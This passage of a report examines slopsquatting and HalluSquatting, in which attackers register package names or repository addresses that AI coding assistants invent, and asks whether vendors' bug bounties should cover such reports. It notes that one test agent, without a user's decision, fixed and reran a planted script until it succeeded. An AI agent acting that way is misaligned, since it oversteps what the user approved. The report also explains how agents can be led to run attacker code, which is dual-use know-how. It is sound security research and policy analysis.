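His experience also shows why invented names are difficult to report. A company that learns of an ordinary software flaw can fix it before the researcher publishes the details. A report of invented names contains what an attacker needs, and each name stays usable until a registry blocks it or someone claims it. On 23 July, Churilov noticed that he had accidentally published his list in his code repository, and he told Socket. He removed the list from the visible files in August, but it stayed in the repository's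 history until 7 November. That day he deleted it there, told PyPI's security team about the exposure, and told Socket that it had lasted longer than he had first reported. By then, the list had been public for more than six months without PyPI's team knowing.

He no longer prints invented names that an outsider could register, including those his earlier versions made public. Like Spracklen and colleagues, he gives the models' raw answers only to verified researchers who ask for them.

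## Whether these hallucinations count as vulnerabilities

Some of the vendors' reasons for refusing these reports concern what counts as a vulnerability, and others concern what a company can sensibly pay for. These questions are separate, because a company can exclude a real vulnerability from its bounty program or pay for a report of something that isn't one.

Piao and colleagues describe two ways of thinking about AI flaws. In one, only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether the attacker tricked a database or a language model. In the other, AI flaws need their own policies because they come from patterns a model learned from data, which nobody wrote or can simply correct. Vendors accepted AI flaws most often, 91 percent of the time, when their policies defined a flaw by its outcome, meaning the security goal it violates, such as keeping one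 customer's data from another.

Slopsquatting is serious because an attacker's code runs on someone's computer, but that computer usually doesn't belong to the company that made the model.

### Whether the attack crosses a boundary

A bounty program normally covers a company's own products and systems, because the company can let outsiders test them and can then fix them. When a chatbot recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker who publishes malicious code under that name gets no access to the vendor's servers, other customers' accounts or the model. The code runs on the user's computer because the user installed it. This is a good reason to say that such a chat answer is not a failure of the vendor's security.

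This reason is weaker when the vendor's own software runs on the user's computer. Google and Mozilla pay for reports of browser flaws that let a website run code on a visitor's machine, even though the attacker never touches their servers. A coding agent is also the vendor's program, and it acts with permissions the user gave it. In the HalluSquatting tests, the user asked for one project and the agent downloaded a stranger's copy instead.

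OpenClaw replied that an attack like this bypasses no login, approval step or other control. That is accurate, because the agent doesn't check whether the address is the right one, but a missing check can itself be a vulnerability. For example, most security teams would call it a vulnerability if a program accepted any certificate by default, even though an impostor would have nothing to bypass. The disagreement is over whether an agent should check that it is fetching what the user asked for. Under OpenClaw's threat model, the person who installs the skill is responsible for that check.

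### Whether the user decides

Forum posts and manuals also recommend packages that don't exist, as MikroORM's official instructions did, and nobody pays a bounty for those mistakes. A chatbot only writes text, and the user chooses whether to run any command it suggests. Piao and colleagues compare this with a spell checker, whose maker isn't expected to stop it from correcting the spelling in abusive or false text.

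The user's choice is a safeguard only if the user can see that something is wrong. Once an attacker has registered the name, the command works normally and the package can look like a legitimate new one.

Security teams don't usually dismiss a flaw just because the victim has to do something. CVSS, the standard 10-point scale for the severity of vulnerabilities, has a field for whether an attack needs the user's participation. According to *CVE-2021-24105 Detail*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, Microsoft gave dependency confusion a score of 8.4, with no user participation needed. Changing only that field to "required" lowers the score to 7.8, and both scores count as high. CVSS doesn't establish whether something is a vulnerability, but the small difference shows that needing the user's participation doesn't make an attack harmless.

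An agent may run the model's text as a command. The user may still have to approve it, but someone who knows only a project's name can't tell whether the owner's name in the address is right. The HalluSquatting paper, *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, argues that relying on human approval is increasingly impractical because agents are becoming more autonomous. The paper doesn't measure how often users would catch a wrong address, so this is a prediction, though a reasonable one. It also describes an agent that found a syntax error in the researchers' planted script and, without a user's decision, fixed it and ran the script again until it succeeded.

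### Whether the defect is repeatable

A security team has to reproduce a flaw before it can fix the flaw or check that a fix works. Meta, for example, excludes AI problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced", according to Piao and colleagues. Many invented names fail this test because the model never generates them again.

Other names recur almost every time, and some agents repeat the same mistake often enough for any engineer to see it. For each of two projects, Gemini CLI answered 72 percent of 50 requests with a wrong address that an outsider could have registered. It never did this for three other projects. A security team could easily reproduce a report about one of the first two projects, but it might fail to reproduce a general report that "Gemini CLI invents repositories", depending on which project it tried.

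The mistakes also follow a pattern. When models get the owner of a GitHub project wrong, they often use the project's name as the owner's name too, as in `invented-project/invented-project`. All six models in the HalluSquatting tests did this, in 40 of the 60 combinations of model and recent project. An attacker could therefore guess some addresses without querying a model. Individual answers vary, but a vendor can reproduce the pattern and test whether a change removes it.

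Security teams already accept as vulnerabilities some flaws that attackers can exploit only some of the time. A race condition, for example, occurs only when two operations happen in a particular order, and an attacker may need thousands of attempts to trigger it. An attacker who has registered a name that an AI invented also gets many attempts, because each user who makes a similar request provides another one. Even if the attack is unlikely to work on any one user, it is more likely to work on at least one of many.

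### Whether anyone can patch it

OpenAI says it excludes model safety issues because they are not separate bugs it can fix directly. The evidence supports this for invented names in chat answers and for most wrong security advice.

But vendors can change the software around a model, and an application maker can have that software check every address before a download. A flaw reported in an agent therefore has an obvious remedy even if the model never improves. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty already allows for reports of flaws with such a remedy.

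The lack of a patch is also a poor test of whether something is a vulnerability. Microsoft stated in its description of dependency confusion on the NIST page that changing the package repositories would not fix the problem, and that users had to reconfigure their installation tools and workflows. It still treated the problem as a vulnerability and rated it severe. Piao and colleagues conclude from the vendors' statements that AI companies are shipping products they admit they may never be able to fix, or at least not directly.

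A company may still reasonably decline to pay for reports of flaws it can't fix, because the payments would mostly bring in more reports of the same problem.

### Whether somebody else is at fault

Each company involved can truthfully say that the attack depends on someone else's mistake. The model maker didn't register the package or run the command, and the application maker didn't invent the name. The registry can't know that a new package has a name that some model tends to invent, and the user could have checked the package before installing it.

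This is why the model maker, the application maker and the platform pointed to one another in a circle when they replied to the HalluSquatting report. Each company named a real cause, but when an attack requires several steps, whoever is responsible for one step can always point to another.

It makes more sense to ask who could stop the attack with the least disruption. For a cloned repository, that is the application maker, whose program issues the download command and could check the address first. GitHub is badly placed to help. The HalluSquatting researchers suggest that it could refuse a repository name already used by another owner, but programmers routinely copy a project to their own account under the same name to work on it, and the rule would prevent this to stop a few squatters.

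When a chatbot suggests a package that doesn't exist, the registry can often address the risk better than the model maker, because reserving the name protects the users of every model. The model maker can reduce the number of bad suggestions, but it can't stop a stranger from uploading a package under that name. It is therefore sensible for the model maker to refer such reports to the registry, as long as the registry has a way to receive them, which was the problem with npm.

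Circular referrals are easiest to end when one company makes both the model and the application, as Google does with Gemini CLI, because it has nobody else to refer the report to. For other products, Piao and colleagues recommend that application makers either forward relevant reports to the model maker or publish which AI services they use and where to report problems with them. Either step would help reports reach the right company but wouldn't oblige it to act, as the unanswered referral at Anthropic shows.

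### Whether there are too many names

The invented names in Churilov's survey cost about 51 cents each to produce. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, produced 605 of them. OpenAI usually pays at least $200 for a security finding. If a vendor paid that much for each of the model's names, the total would be $121,000, and somebody could run a new survey the following week. Nearly all of the money would go to names no attacker had used, because outsiders register so few of them.

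This is the strongest of the vendors' practical arguments. It rules out paying for each name, but vendors could still pay for the underlying problem. Security teams commonly treat several reports with the same root cause as one finding, so a single coding mistake that affects a hundred pages of a website earns one reward. PyPI's security team and Socket both reviewed Churilov's long list as a single submission, which suggests handling names in bulk is practical when nobody is asking for money.

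### Dependency confusion, which companies paid for

Alex Birsan's work on dependency confusion is the closest example of companies paying bounties for this kind of attack. He got the idea from a file of PayPal's internal code, which listed both public packages and private ones that did not exist on npm, according to PortSwigger's *Bug hunter rewarded with $130k payout for ‘dependency confusion’ vulnerability* (2021). He wondered whether PayPal's systems would fetch a public package he published under a private package's name.

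Many companies had set up their package managers to check both a private and a public registry, and in one researcher's tests the public package took priority. An attacker could also give the public copy a very high version number so that it looked like an update. Automated build systems fetched the packages without a developer typing or approving anything.

In the second half of 2020, Birsan found hundreds of internal JavaScript package names that nobody had claimed on npm. Some came from code that companies had published on their websites without realising it listed their internal packages. According to SecurityWeek's *Software Dependencies Exposed Microsoft, Apple to High-Impact Attacks*, his packages recorded only the username, computer name, current folder and internet address of each installation. That was enough for each company to find the affected machine. More than 35 organisations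 were vulnerable. Microsoft paid him $40,000, and Apple, PayPal and Shopify paid $30,000 each.

Birsan's attack resembles slopsquatting, since in both somebody registers an unclaimed name and waits for a computer to install the package. That similarity is a reason to pay for reports of slopsquatting too, but the companies that paid Birsan were in a different position from a model maker. They owned the computers on which his code ran, had chosen the settings that let it in, and could fix the problem themselves. Yelp told BleepingComputer that it had patched its systems within a day.

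The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's entry *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise* describes how organisations made such repairs one repository or build at a time. For Python, they could change pip's `--extra-index-url` setting, which adds a registry to the usual public one, to `--index-url`, which replaces it. A company that makes only a chatbot cannot change such settings on its customers' machines.

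The companies in these accounts paid mainly because they were victims, not because they had made a faulty tool. Microsoft comes closest to being both, because it also sells Azure Artifacts, a service for storing private packages. It told BleepingComputer that it had made small improvements to the service but considered the root cause a design flaw in package managers that only reconfiguration could address.

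For slopsquatting, the precedent applies first to the company whose developers installed the package. If a researcher showed that a bank's build system had installed a harmless test package under a name an AI had invented, the bank would have the same reasons to pay that Yelp had. The maker of a coding agent is somewhere in between, because it doesn't own the machine but does control the step that fetches the package, and can change that step for all its customers at once.

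The researcher also needs permission. All of Birsan's targets had given it, through public bounty programs or private agreements. Someone who publishes a package under an invented name can't know whose computer will install it, so the safest demonstration is on the researcher's own machine.

Attackers have since used the technique. Microsoft describes a campaign in which attackers used three publisher identities to publish npm packages under the prefixes of nine organisations. The packages ran their code automatically during installation and collected information about the machine.

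### Typosquatting, which registries handle as abuse

When a developer mistypes a package's name and installs malware, the registry removes the package and can block the name. The package manager installed the package the developer named, so its maker has no defect to fix.

Birsan thought his own attack was quite different from typosquatting because it "does not necessarily require any sort of manual input from the victim", as he said in a statement quoted by Firstpost. The same distinction applies to the two forms of slopsquatting. A developer who copies a bad command from a chat is in much the same position as one who mistypes a name, but an agent that installs a package on its own is more like the build systems Birsan targeted.

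The comparison with typosquatting is imperfect, though, because an invented name, unlike a typing error, comes from a commercial product that its maker can measure and improve. The same product may also give the same wrong name to thousands of people. So even when the name appears in a chat answer, the registry shouldn't be solely responsible for protecting users. But this is a better argument for asking model makers to monitor and reduce invented names than for paying bounties for them.

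### How the standards classify the problem

Four public reference systems cover parts of this problem, and they classify it differently because each has its own purpose.

OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 list puts hallucination under "Misinformation", and one of its examples is an attacker who finds package names that coding assistants often invent and publishes malware under them. Piao and colleagues report that HackerOne and Bugcrowd have added OWASP's list to their own vulnerability classifications, but this doesn't oblige any vendor to accept reports of such hallucinations.

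MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. One entry, "Publish Hallucinated Entities", covers registering packages, websites and other things that a model has made up. The entry shows that security specialists recognise the attack, but not whose product is defective, because a technique can also exploit normal behaviour. Phishing emails, for instance, don't require a flaw in the email program.

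CWE, also run by MITRE, lists types of software weakness. It has no entry specifically for invented package names, but "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output" fits an agent that acts on a made-up address without checking it. That entry places the weakness in the application that uses the model's answer. A chatbot that only displays the answer fits the description less well.

The rules of CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. They also cover conditions that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. An agent that fetches the wrong project could meet this definition if the unwritten policy is to fetch only what the user asked for. A wrong name that a chatbot gives only rarely would be much harder to fit under the definition.

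One CVE number, CVE-2021-24105, covers the whole class of dependency confusion attacks. MITRE's *Package Managers Configurations Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2021) lists the affected product as "Package Manager Configurations" and the version as "N/A", and its description covers package managers for Python, .NET, Java and JavaScript. A CVE can therefore describe a problem that affects many tools and has no single faulty version. But Microsoft assigned this number itself, and a company that considers hallucination a quality issue has little reason to do the same.

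None of the vendors' published replies to the HalluSquatting report mentions a CVE number, and Churilov doesn't report one for the package names. OpenClaw told the researchers that an attack relying only on prompt injection is "not CVE-class" unless it also bypasses a separate control. Such a CVE may still exist, and a vendor could assign one to a particular agent's missing check without using the word "hallucination".

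### Three possible scope rules

A company could write its bug bounty rules in several ways to accept some of these reports without paying for every wrong answer. The three examples below are illustrations, and no vendor has adopted them in this form.

Under the automatic-download rule, the vendor accepts a report if its own product responds to an ordinary request by fetching something from an address or name that the product made up and an outsider could register. Some vendors that actively support reports of AI flaws already have a similar condition. Piao and colleagues quote one that accepts certain flaws only when a model's output changes "the state of a victim's account or data".

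The researcher could prove the problem without registering anything. In most of their tests on Gemini CLI and Cursor's command-line tool, the HalluSquatting researchers had the agent output a log of the commands it chose, then checked whether the address was free. This avoids putting more test packages on public registries, where strangers might install them.

A vendor could escape the rule by adding an approval button. The product would then download only what the user approved, but a user who can't recognise a wrong address would be no safer. The rule should therefore also cover downloads that the user approved without being warned that the agent had guessed the address.

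It is also difficult to decide how often the mistake must happen. If the vendor copied the 50 percent requirement from OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty and applied it to the download alone, four of the six coding assistants in the main HalluSquatting test would meet it. Cursor and Copilot Chat, which fetched the researchers' copy in 7 of 20 runs, would not. Yet a product that sends a third of its users to an attacker's copy has a serious problem. A threshold of one in ten would be more sensible for an attack that doesn't depend on reaching a particular victim, although proving that a product meets it would take more test runs.

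Under the one-cause rule, the vendor pays once for each cause of hallucinated names, however many names it produces. The report must include a sample of the names, a measurement of the problem on new requests, and a change that would reduce it. For example, a researcher might show that an agent guesses a project's owner by repeating the project's name, and that requiring the agent to search prevents this. Later reports of the same behaviour would count as duplicates.

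This would deal with the large number of names, but people would argue about what counts as one cause. A vendor could say that all hallucinations have the same cause, that researchers published it years ago, and that every new report is a duplicate, while a researcher could split one cause into twenty. Dependency confusion shows that both sides can have a point, since the whole class received one CVE number but several companies each paid Birsan for the flaw in their own systems.

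The rule also gives researchers little reason to keep looking once somebody has claimed the reward. A vendor could still accept later lists of names without payment and pass them on to the registries.

Under the recurring-name rule, the vendor accepts a report of a wrong chat answer if the answer names something an outsider can register and the same name keeps coming back. The vendor would write its own variations of the request and require the name to appear in, say, a tenth of the answers, so that researchers couldn't rely on one peculiar prompt that always produces it.

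This is the only one of the three rules written specifically for chat answers, and it is the hardest to run. The vendor would have to check with a registry whether the name is available, as Churilov did, and it would hold a growing list of names that attackers would want. Blocking one name wouldn't stop the model from inventing another. It is also impossible to predict how many reports would qualify, because the 2024 repetition test did not reword its prompts.

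### The rules applied to five cases

| Case | Automatic-download rule | One-cause rule | Recurring-name rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot suggests an invented package | Rejected, because the user installs it | Accepted if the researcher shows a cause and a workable change | Accepted if the name is free and comes back often |
| An agent installs an invented package by itself | Accepted | Accepted once for the missing check | Accepted if the name comes back often |
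| An agent clones a repository from an invented address | Accepted | Accepted once for the way it guesses the owner | Accepted if the address is free and comes back often |
| A chatbot gives a false login address | Rejected, unless an agent opens the address itself | Possible, for instance if the chatbot fails to search | Accepted if the whole domain is for sale and comes back often |
| A chatbot gives wrong security advice | Rejected | Usually rejected, because no single change would fix it | Rejected, because there is nothing to register |

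The rules differ most clearly on packages that a model suggests. Under the automatic-download rule, the vendor would reject the attack that Lanyado demonstrated in 2023, because he installed the package himself. The same package would qualify if an agent installed it, even if the model's answer were identical. Whether rejecting Lanyado's attack is a fault in the rule depends on how much weight one gives to the user's decision.

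All three rules can lead to a reward for the cloned repository, but the vendor would be paying for different things: the unsafe download, the model's tendency to guess repository owners, or one particular address. Paying for one address would be a poor use of money because GitHub has new trending projects every day.

The login address is the least certain case. A made-up page on a bank's real site would fail the recurring-name rule, because only the bank can create that page. An unregistered domain could pass if the chatbot repeated it often enough. A vendor using the one-cause rule might accept a report that its chatbot answers questions about small banks' login pages from memory, because the vendor could fix that by making the chatbot search first. But the search might return a scammer's page, so the fix would not remove the danger.

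Wrong advice mostly falls outside all three rules, even when it is dangerous and repeated. A researcher could argue under the one-cause rule that needless advice to look for spyware, as in the study of technology-facilitated abuse, is a single recurring mistake. But if the vendor accepted that argument, it would have to consider any repeated factual error that might affect someone's safety, and its security team would soon be reviewing medical and legal answers. The recurring-name rule, by contrast, is too narrow, because it excludes a predictable example password that an attacker can exploit without registering anything.

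Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track problems with what models say, through a dedicated reporting channel and by monitoring use, but they don't argue that bounties should cover these problems. For wrong advice, tracking is more useful than a bounty because the vendor needs to know how often a mistake occurs and whom it affects, and it can't learn either from a single striking example.

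Of the three, the automatic-download rule would be the easiest to defend today. It covers cases where the user has the least chance to intervene and the vendor has a specific step to change. Paying once per cause would limit the cost. Researchers could report recurring names in chat answers to the registries through an unpaid channel, which would do more good than submitting them to a model maker's bounty program.
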